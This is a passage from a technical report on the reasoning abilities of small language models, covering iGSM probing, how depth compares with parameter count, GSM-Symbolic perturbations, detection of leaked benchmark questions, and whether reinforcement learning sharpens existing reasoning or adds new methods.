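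For wrong solutions, the researchers looked at the first quantity the model calculated too early. On problems with 23 operations, the sixth probe wrongly classified 58% of these quantities as possible and useful to calculate next, compared with an overall error rate of 1.3%. This is weaker evidence about planning, because the hidden state at the end of one sentence is bound to contain information about how the next sentence will begin, even if that sentence is wrong.

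Probes can show that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues therefore changed hidden states by patching and checked whether the answer changed. The probes' mistakes also match the model's, which makes it likely that this model does use the information.

### Why the number of layers matters

Ye and colleagues then varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count roughly fixed by making the deeper models narrower. The table gives average scores over all their tests, on problems within and beyond the training range.

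| Layers | About 124 million parameters | About twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

Doubling the parameters never added more than 2.5 points, and with four layers it seems to have lowered the score. Going from four layers to eight added about 20 points. Beyond eight layers the averages rose slowly, partly because they include easy problems that every deeper model solved. On problems with 32 operations and the question at the end, the larger four-layer model scored 27.3% and the smaller 20-layer model scored 87.4%.

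The likely reason is that the model has to plan. The first quantity in a solution must depend on nothing else, and it is often far from the question in the graph. To pick it, the model has to trace the arrows back from the question using only its layers, before it writes anything. When the researchers probed each layer separately, they found that early layers identified needed quantities close to the question and later layers identified those further away.

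Theoretical work supports this. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer (the type of network behind all these models) with a fixed number of layers can solve only a limited class of problems, even if its width grows with the length of the input. Such a transformer probably can't always decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, but one whose number of layers grows even slowly with input length can. Deciding whether a problem's answer depends on a given quantity is a very similar task.

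Repeating one layer can work as well as stacking different ones. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained models on a version of iGSM written only as equations between symbols. A model with one layer scored 24.5%. A model that ran one layer eight times in a row scored 73.2%, the same as a model with eight separate layers and about eight times the parameters. Here the score depended far more on the number of successive passes than on the number of parameters.

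Saunshi and colleagues found a milder version of this in models trained on general text. A model with repeated layers predicted text less well than a full model of the same depth, but it came much closer to the full model on reasoning tasks than on tasks that rely on memorised facts. This fits Xu and colleagues' conjecture that reasoning needs fewer parameters than knowledge does.

Ye and colleagues add that if the training solutions spelled out the backward search ("to find the organs in the marsh, first find the organs in a manatee"), the model could write its plan down instead of working it out inside its layers, and would need less depth. Many reasoning models now write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the finding about depth doesn't necessarily apply to them and doesn't prove that Limite needed its 48 layers. A plan of eight steps also doesn't require eight layers, since one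 layer may carry out several steps.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Ye and colleagues counted a solution only when its steps and its answer were both right. This sets a high standard, but it hides how often a right answer comes with wrong steps. Puduppully and colleagues separated the two. They trained models of the same size by the same recipe in the medium setting, then had a program check each written solution, or trace. A trace is valid if:

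- every letter it uses has an earlier definition;
- each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes;
- the arithmetic is right;
- the last step defines the quantity in the question.

In the manatee problem, a model might add the number of manatees to the number of ilea when it should add the number of salivary glands. There are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, so the result would be right, but the trace would be invalid.

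The table gives results for 4,096 problems at each length. The last column shows the scores that Ye and colleagues reported.

| Operations | Right answer | Right answer and valid steps | Share of right answers with invalid steps | Original study, right answer and valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% | 91.8% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% | 87.9% |
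| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% | 84.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% | 76.8% |

Within the training range, a right answer nearly always comes with valid steps. At 23 operations, almost a third of right answers do not. It would be easy to conclude that the answer depends less and less on the steps as problems get longer, but the counts behind the table don't support that. From 20 operations to 23, about a third of the invalid traces reach the right answer at every length. What changes is how many traces are invalid, which rises from 810 to 2,361. And at 23 operations a valid trace leads to the right answer 94% of the time, so the steps still make a large difference. (The other 6% are possible because the program checks which quantities a step uses, but not how it combines them.)

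Many of the lucky answers also come from the design of iGSM. Of the 750 right answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 377 had a step that used the wrong quantity but was otherwise well formed. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the correct value. In another 119, a later step multiplied the mistake by zero. Such coincidences are much more common in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and any product with a zero is zero. The 31.6% therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real word problems.

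Another 352 of the 750 traces could not be parsed, for example because a step used an undefined letter. None of the 750 failed on arithmetic. A reader who checked only the format and the arithmetic would have passed just over half of the traces, because the mistakes in those show up only when they are compared with the problem.

The two studies agree to within a point at 15 operations, but at 23 the original score is 37 points higher, and nobody has explained why. When Puduppully and colleagues repeated their training, the model got 47.3% of answers right at 23 operations instead of 58.0%, so chance in training matters a good deal. Doubling the training gave 58.5%, and 71% of the right answers had valid steps, instead of 68%. The model's success within its training range is easy to reproduce, while its success on longer problems is real but varies from run to run.

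Rewarding valid steps helps a little. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on similar problems of up to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. Rewarding the steps as well as the answer raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4–5%. An attempt counted as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

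### Training on scrambled or unrelated steps

Puduppully and colleagues also trained some models with the solution to a different problem before each correct answer, and others with the right solution but its first few sentences scrambled into a random string of tokens. They trained one model on answers alone. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

| Training solutions | 5 operations | 10 operations | 15 operations | 23 operations |
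|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 100% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| None, answer only | 98.2% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 17.7% |
| From another problem | 96.5% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 17.4% |

About 15% of the answers are 0, so a model that always answered 0 would score about the same as the last two rows at 23 operations.

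The answer-only model solves nearly every five-operation problem without writing any steps, so 12 layers are enough to find the relevant quantities and calculate them. At 10 operations it fails on about four problems in ten, and at 15 it does little better than always guessing zero. On short problems, a written solution may therefore have no part in producing the answer. For example, the model trained on other problems' solutions writes irrelevant steps about tinned peas and then correctly gives the number of bones in a shark.

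On longer problems the steps matter, but they don't have to be readable. The models trained on scrambled sentences learned to write scrambled text of their own before continuing normally. None of their traces was valid. In one example, two later steps used the letters B and K, which no readable step had defined, and gave them the correct values, 13 and 22. The scrambled text still worked as a place to store results, though less reliably than proper sentences. In another example, the model took the wrong number from the scrambled text and got the problem wrong.

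### Planning, or the usual path to the answer

Ye and colleagues treat the short solutions as evidence that the model plans. Puduppully and colleagues point to a simpler explanation. In every training problem, the question asks for the quantity at the end of the graph, which no other quantity depends on. A model could always work towards that quantity without checking what the question needs.

To test this, they kept each problem's text but asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, the new question might be about salivary glands, which makes both organ totals irrelevant. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included an irrelevant quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems, with more to ignore, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the irrelevant quantities were steps toward the quantity originally asked about, although such steps made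 up at most 28% of the irrelevant quantities the model could have added.

So the model does tend to head for the usual end point, and Puduppully and colleagues are right that the standard test can't distinguish this from planning. But they go too far when they treat the result as a failure to select. Even in the larger problems, about 90% of the correct solutions to changed questions contained nothing irrelevant. A model that only followed the usual path would surely have added irrelevant steps much more often. The probe for needed quantities also adjusts to a changed question with 93% to 96% accuracy, which suggests that the model mostly works out what the question requires.

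The short solutions depend on the training data. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, the model did the same. At 15 operations, only 40% of its solutions contained no irrelevant quantities, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary model. It was less accurate than the ordinary model at 15 operations, with 86.5%, but more accurate at 23, with 68.7% and 67.0% in a second run. It probably did better at 23 because solutions that calculate everything are longer, so it had been trained to write more steps. How long a problem is for a model depends on the length of the solutions in its training data as well as the number of operations in the question.

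### How far template sentences stand in for real wording

Formulating an iGSM problem correctly means recovering its graph, and the wording makes this about as easy as it can be. Every statement has the form "the number of each X's Y equals" something. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out common sense, such as the fact that a burning candle gets shorter. They kept irrelevant sentences, and a model still has to learn some categories, such as which things are organs and which are animals. The problems contain no synonyms, pronouns or misleading phrases of the kind Patel and colleagues put into SVAMP.

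This makes the results useful for testing the two readings of the claim. A model with 124 million parameters solves 15-operation problems almost perfectly, which supports the size reading. If the comprehension reading were right, a model that has learned to interpret these sentences should keep solving the problems as they get longer, but it doesn't. A 23-operation problem has more sentences to keep track of than a 15-operation one, but the sentences are no harder, and the typical mistake is to use the wrong quantity in a step.

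Even when problems are written from templates, a model can learn a skill only for particular words. Zhang and colleagues worded the same graphs as problems in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They first trained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting and a varying share of two-operation problems in a second, then trained them on both settings with reinforcement learning. The models learned to solve problems in the second setting, including ones with 20 operations, if it had made up 1% of the first stage of training, but not if it had made up 0.1% or none.

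The logic was the same in both settings, so these models had not learned it in a form they could apply to any nouns. A child who can add up animals in zoos doesn't need separate lessons for teachers in schools. Reinforcement learning may exaggerate the failure, though, because it needs some successes to build on. For most everyday subjects, general text would provide the 1% of very simple examples that the models needed.

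Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tested how well the method works in ordinary training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, mostly web text, and replaced 0.09% of the tokens with 500,000 iGSM problems of up to 10 operations. They trained a comparison model the same way but without these problems. They tested both models with three worked examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 4.3%.

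| Operations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With iGSM problems | 99.6% | 78.9% | 56.4% | 40.4% | 19.1% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Without | 39.2% | 16.4% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 2.6% |

A tiny share of generated problems made a large difference, but the model still scored far below the near-perfect specialised models. Bordt and Pawelczyk report a small but statistically significant ability to solve problems longer than those in training. At 12 operations, the model scores only two points above guessing. They say shortcuts don't explain this ability and give an example of a perfect 11-step solution, but one example doesn't show how many of the correct answers had valid steps.

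Size mattered more in this experiment than in the specialised ones. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did better than the one in the table, one with 546 million did worse, and one with 179 million failed even on the simplest problems. Yet the GPT-2 model that Ye and colleagues trained has only 124 million parameters. It was trained only on iGSM, for about 39 billion tokens, while the 179-million-parameter model was trained on about 180 million tokens of iGSM mixed with a thousand times as much other text. A network of this size can evidently learn the method, but ordinary training may not include enough of these problems for it to do so.

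## Reworded problems, irrelevant details and leaked test questions

Ye and colleagues could keep their test problems out of the training data because they generated both. When a model has trained on text from the web, researchers have to look for signs that it is recalling answers. They mostly do this by changing the names and numbers in a known problem, adding a fact that doesn't affect the answer, or testing the model on questions written after its training ended.

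| Check | What a steady score makes unlikely | What else could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | The model recalls the answer to that exact question | Harder arithmetic |
| An irrelevant fact | The model uses every number it finds | A fact that people might also think relevant |
| Questions written after training | The model has seen the question in any wording | Harder questions |

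A model that has learned a general method for a type of problem can pass all three tests, even if it learned the method from thousands of near-identical examples.

### One problem changed twice

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis.

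For the first check, if x is Friday's number and y is Saturday's, the answer is x + y + 2x, and any suitable values give a new problem. If Amina picks 67 plums on Friday and 85 on Saturday, the total is 67 + 85 + 134 = 286. A model that only repeats the memorised answer, 190, will get this wrong.

The second check adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Oliver still has 190, because size doesn't affect the count. Both OpenAI's o1-mini and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model subtracted the five and answered 185.

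The wrong answer suggests which step failed. The model gets 185 by doing correct arithmetic on the wrong expression, so its mistake was in setting up the problem. A model that set up the right sum but forgot to carry the 2 would answer 170.

### The drops on GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates like this one and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 sets of 100 questions. They restricted the numbers so that the answers made sense, for example so that a division came out whole, and checked ten versions of each template by hand. They then tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples and prompting them to write a chain of thought.

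Other sets include added clauses that do affect the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the cost to $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces it to $18.

The table gives scores for three small models and two much stronger ones. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the 50 sets.

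| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 53.0% | 41.4 ± 3.6% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 85.0% | 80.7 ± 2.9% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 88.0% | 82.1 ± 3.4% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9 ± 1.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7 ± 1.8% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

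Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The last two columns show the largest drops, but the clauses column is hard to interpret because extra clauses add steps and errors compound. The researchers note that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step, so we can't work out how much compounding to expect.

The second column has caused the most argument. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Leaked questions could explain this, but it could also be that the originals happened to be slightly easier. All 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so easier questions would raise every model's score.

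The size of the drops is also in dispute. Write a for a model's score on the original questions, m for its average on the 50 new sets and s for their standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues' test amounts to calculating

(a − m) / (s / √50).

The formula gives about 10 for Phi-3-mini, which would rule out chance. But it treats the original score as exact, though that score comes from only 100 questions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) argues for a test that allows for chance in both of the scores being compared. A simple check is to treat the original questions as a 51st set and calculate (a − m) / s, which gives 1.5 for Phi-3-mini, 1.7 for Phi-3.5-mini and 3.3 for Phi-2. Values below 2 are common by chance, so only Phi-2's drop stands out.

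Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

### Arithmetic slips or errors of understanding

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They fitted this equation to each model's answers:

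ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + b × V + u_i.

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term u_i accounts for differences in difficulty between templates, and b measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. They refitted the equation 2,000 times to random selections of the templates to see how much b depended on the choice of questions.

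The effect was significant for eight of the 20 models. If changing the questions made no difference, about one would be significant by chance. The effect was significant for three of the seven models with at most four billion parameters (Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini). The other four may still have a drop that is too small to detect with 100 templates.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. To test whether this affected the scores, they measured the size of each question's numbers by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. For Oliver's 44 and 58, the sum is 1.64 + 1.76, or about 3.4. For 144 and 258, it would be about 4.6. When they added this measure to the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

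Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection and showed that two models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But those models have 9 and 14 billion parameters, so we can't conclude much about smaller ones from this result.

A better way to separate the two kinds of error is to have the model write a program and let a computer do the sums. If the drop disappears, the trouble was arithmetic. If it remains, the model is setting up the problem wrongly. Długosz and colleagues did this by rewriting the eight worked examples in several formats:

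- **Phi-2** still did worse on the new versions when the examples were in reworded English, but not when they were Python functions. Its drop therefore looks like weak arithmetic.
- **Gemma-2B** still did worse after a simple rewording, but not when the examples first listed the given quantities and the quantity to find. The researchers infer that it has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to what. However, it scored only about 10% in the original study, so this diagnosis rests on very few solved problems.
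- **Phi-3.5-mini** did worse with one of the two Python formats, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.0495). If the effect is real, arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

An effect can also lose significance because the results are noisy, so the loss is weaker evidence than it sounds. A more direct test would correct the arithmetic in the models' wrong solutions and count how many answers become right.

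These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer small models seem less affected by changes to names and numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained with DURIT did no worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. Pythagoras-Prover-4B lost only three points when Leang and colleagues altered the miniF2F statements.

### Irrelevant details

The statistical objections hardly matter for the last column of the earlier table. Phi-3-mini's score fell from 80.7% to 18.0% when Mirzadeh and colleagues added one irrelevant fact to each problem, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Arithmetic errors can't explain most of the drop either, because subtracting five small kiwis is easy. Writing a program wouldn't help, since Python would carry out the same unnecessary subtraction.

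The models seem to use any number in the story in their calculations, much as the networks of 2021 did on SVAMP. They are failing to formulate the problem, which supports the view that wording can be a small model's main obstacle. Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably fix this. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model did no better when given eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant fact, although some weaker models improved a lot.

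Some of the added facts are not clearly irrelevant, though. In one problem, sourdough loaves cost $9 and muffins $3. Someone buys ten of each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $63 − $24 = $39. A careful person might do the same, assuming the donation was mentioned for a reason.

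*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found that the leading models of 2026 fail mainly on ambiguous added details and have no trouble with clear ones. In 2024, even strong models failed on clear ones. For example, o1-preview was asked what Liam should pay now for some school supplies and told that prices were 10% lower last year. It calculated last year's price instead.

The leading models of 2026 are far larger than four billion parameters, so their success doesn't show that small models have improved too. But a small model can learn to ignore irrelevant quantities, as Ye and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model did. The Phi models' failures may therefore have more to do with their training data than their size.

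### Changing the logic of a problem

New names and numbers leave a problem's structure alone. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, a study from August, changed the structure itself. Their procedure was:

1. Translate a logic problem into formulas or constraints.
2. Change one operator, for example "or" to "and", or "less than" to "greater than".
3. Run a solver to find out whether the right answer has changed.
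4. Have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edit the original sentence to match the new formula.

Suppose three books stand on a shelf, with the red one leftmost and the blue one to the right of the yellow one. The order is red, yellow, blue. If "right" becomes "left", the order is red, blue, yellow. The answer to "Which book is leftmost?" is still red, but the answer to "Which is rightmost?" changes from blue to yellow. A model that has memorised the original puzzle will still answer blue to the second question.

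The researchers used FOLIO, AR-LSAT and Logical Deduction (puzzles about putting objects in order). The next table shows results for four small models and one larger one. The "switched" columns give the share of problems on which a model went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after one edit that didn't change the correct answer. The last three columns are for edits that did change it.

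| Model | FOLIO, switched | Logical Deduction, switched | FOLIO, change in accuracy | FOLIO, gave the old answer | Logical Deduction, gave the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 41.2% | 19.4% | −27.3 points | 36.2% | 24.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 19.1% | 31.5% | −29.3 points | 30.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.3% | 4.0% | −22.7 points | 15.9% | 3.4% |
| Phi-4-mini (4 billion) | 29.4% | 22.6% | −4.7 points | 23.2% | 18.9% |
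| Gemma-3-27B | 16.2% | 9.7% | −23.3 points | 27.5% | 13.1% |

When the edits didn't change the correct answer, average accuracy barely changed, because the models went from wrong to right on about as many problems as they went from right to wrong. Thatikonda and colleagues interpret this switching as a sign that the models do not reliably follow the logical structure.

Some switching is to be expected, however. An edited problem is a different problem, and even an unchanged one can come out differently on a second attempt. A model that gets 88% right and succeeds or fails independently each time would switch on 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%, of the problems. Qwen3-4B scores 88% on FOLIO and switched on 10%. Gemma-3-1B's rate on FOLIO fell from 41% to 3% when the researchers spent more computation on each answer, so much of its switching was probably chance. (A low rate isn't always good, because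 a model that always gave the same answer would never switch.)

The results for changed answers are more worrying, but the models may not be recalling the old answers. Thatikonda and colleagues count a model as falling back on the old answer if it gives that answer significantly more than 10% of the time. FOLIO has only three possible answers, so guessing would produce the old one about a third of the time, which is close to Gemma-3-1B's 36%.

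The same reasoning applies to the better models. Qwen3-4B got roughly 65% of the edited problems right. If it split the other 35% evenly between the two wrong answers, it would give the answer that was correct before the edit about 17% of the time, and it did so 16% of the time. The 23-point drop in its accuracy therefore seems to come from difficulty with the new problems. Perhaps more of them have the answer "uncertain", which requires a model to rule out both a proof and a disproof.

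On Logical Deduction, Qwen3-4B scored 96% on the unedited puzzles and only 0.3 points lower on versions edited to change the answer. It evidently works out these puzzles from the text. Their sentences are short and explicit, unlike many in FOLIO, which small models also had trouble translating into formal logic.

### Finding leaked questions

Rewording questions can suggest that a model has seen a test before, but writing new ones is a more direct check. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of questions that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty. Its makers kept the set private so that the questions could not leak.

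Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several model families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models showed little or no drop. If GSM1k were harder, the leading models' scores should have dropped too, although they were so high that a small drop might not show.

The study also found that the gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions, which suggests that leaked questions were one cause. Even the worst-affected model families could still solve many problems they had never seen, so the leaks inflated their scores but explain only part of their success.

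Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for leaks by cutting questions short and letting the model continue. One MATH-500 question starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact missing words, "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors.

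A model could hardly guess that ending from the first few words. The table shows how often each model completed a question word for word after seeing the first 60% of it. All three models have more than four billion parameters.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
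| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly. The drop on the newer test is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. The method needs a control like Llama because the last words of a question are often predictable. Even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions when shown 80% of each one.

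The smaller Qwen2.5 models were probably trained on much of the same text, although a model with fewer parameters may have memorised less of it. Their MATH-500 scores, including those in Wang and colleagues' study, could therefore be too high. Comparisons between two training methods on the same model are more reliable, because both methods start with whatever the model had already memorised.

But memorised answers can distort even those comparisons. Other researchers found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gained little or nothing. They suspected that the random rewards were helping Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

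To test this, they needed problems that no model had seen, so they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. The expressions combine whole numbers up to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes. They called the set RandomCalculation. Since the answers are often long decimals, they gave partial credit for close ones. If the right answer is b and the model answers a, the reward is

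r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 10 and the model answers 10.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.725.

On these problems, training with accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions explain the gains from random rewards on MATH-500.

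That is probably a large part of the explanation, but besides being newer than MATH-500, RandomCalculation also differs in having no wording to interpret, decimal answers and graded rewards. New competition problems would have been a closer comparison. Part of the MATH-500 gain also came from the model getting used to the chat format, which had initially lowered its score.

### AIME 2026 and the models released after it

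Students sat AIME 2026 in February, and the problems were public by the time VibeThinker-3B came out in June and Limite in September. The training data for both models could therefore include them.

Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared runs of words with the test questions. This catches copies but can miss rewritten problems, and their training data included rewritten versions of existing problems. Prignano and colleagues added a second filter for examples similar in meaning to the test questions. They checked for leaked questions from every test they report, but a small part of their web text dates from early 2026.

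The reasons to doubt VibeThinker-3B's score are this timing, the limits of word matching, and how much its Qwen relatives had memorised. The last is the weakest, because VibeThinker-3B's base model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family of 2024 and can't have been trained on AIME 2026. Any leak must have come from the later training.

The best evidence comes from models released before the 2026 competitions. Prignano and colleagues tested several of these, including VibeThinker-1.5B, but took the scores for Gemini 3 Pro from other sources.

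| Model | Released | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2025 | HMMT Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | November 2025 | 72.9% | 70.9% | 50.5% | 47.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | November 2025 | 68.0% | 69.4% | 42.6% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 95.0% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 86.4% |
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 92.2% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | September 2026 | 87.0% | 90.2% | 78.0% | 67.8% |
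| Limite 1B | September 2026 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 91.4% | 83.6% |

VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 70.9% on an AIME exam that did not exist when the model was released. Leaked questions can't explain that score, so a model this small can solve most AIME problems that are new to it. It scored only two points higher on the 2025 exam, whose questions could have been in its training data.

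The three later models scored 2 to 4 points higher on AIME 2026 than on AIME 2025, which either a leak or a slightly easier exam could explain. On HMMT they scored 8 to 10 points lower in 2026, whereas leaked 2026 problems would have raised their scores. Gemini 3 Pro, which is older than the 2026 competition, also dropped by 11 points, so the 2026 problems probably included a few very hard ones. The table therefore shows no sign of a leak in the later models, but it can't rule one out, because they might have seen both years' problems.

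Differences of a few points between two AIME exams mean little. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas make error bars too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly in one run, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would do the same in 4% of runs. Limite's reported standard error of 0.54 points accounts for random variation between runs, but not for the choice of those 30 problems.

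Xu and colleagues did their own test of VibeThinker-3B on new questions, using LeetCode programming contests, and 123 of its 128 programs passed. The contests ran from 25 April to 31 May 2026, and the model's technical report is dated 15 June. Training in several stages takes time, so the model had probably not seen most of these problems. Only three of the 13 other models listed did better: GPT-5.3-Codex with 128, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 127 and Gemini 3 Flash with 124.

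This makes it unlikely that VibeThinker-3B simply recalls published solutions. The contests test programming rather than mathematics, so they don't rule out leaked questions in the AIME score. They also included only 32 different problems, some of which may have resembled older ones. The ranking is also odd, because GLM-5 passed 98 of 128 here but beats VibeThinker-3B by 55.0% to 38.6% on OJBench. The contests may suit the small model unusually well, or the models may have run under different settings.

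The parameters of VibeThinker-3B and Limite are public, so anyone can give the models only the start of each AIME 2026 question and check whether they complete it, as Wu and colleagues did with older tests. Changing the numbers in those questions would be harder, because competition problems often depend on particular values. The 2027 AIME questions will be new to every model in the table.

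## Whether training adds reasoning or brings out what is already there

The scores on new competition problems show that small models can solve problems they haven't seen, but they don't show when the models acquired this ability. It could have come from pretraining on general text, distillation, or reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Researchers disagree most about the role of reinforcement learning.

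Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning improves "sampling efficiency" without adding new reasoning. On this view, known as sharpening, the model could already write the correct solutions before reinforcement learning, and training only makes them more likely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, accept that many set-ups only sharpen a model, but they argue that suitable training can also teach a model methods it could not carry out before, which is known as acquisition.

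### What repeated attempts can show

Sharpening and acquisition both raise pass@1, so researchers try to distinguish them by comparing models on pass@k with a large k. If the base model can write a correct solution, even rarely, it should do so at least once in several hundred attempts. The table gives an invented example with four problems. The percentages in the first four rows are a model's chances of solving each problem on one attempt.

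| | Before training | After sharpening | After acquiring a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Problem 2 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Problem 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Problem 4 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Average pass@1 | 10.5% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Average pass@256 | 74.9% | 55.6% | 99.9% |

On problem 3, a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, while a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt has only a 22.6% chance. Sharpening more than triples pass@1 but lowers pass@256, because the model has almost stopped using the approach that occasionally worked on problem 3. The two trained models have similar pass@1 scores, and the new method for problem 4 shows up only in pass@256.

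To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are right. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If two of eight attempts are right, the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

In this debate, "unsolvable" means that a model failed to solve a problem in a few hundred attempts. The model may still have a small chance of success. Yue and colleagues note that even randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce a correct solution with enough attempts.

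### Where base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, well above this report's limit for a small model. The researchers used six maths tests, allowing 128 attempts per problem on most of them and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and another school competition. On every test, the trained models led with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts per problem reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

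On AIME 2024, a seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

The researchers also trained a seven-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those and on 821 others.

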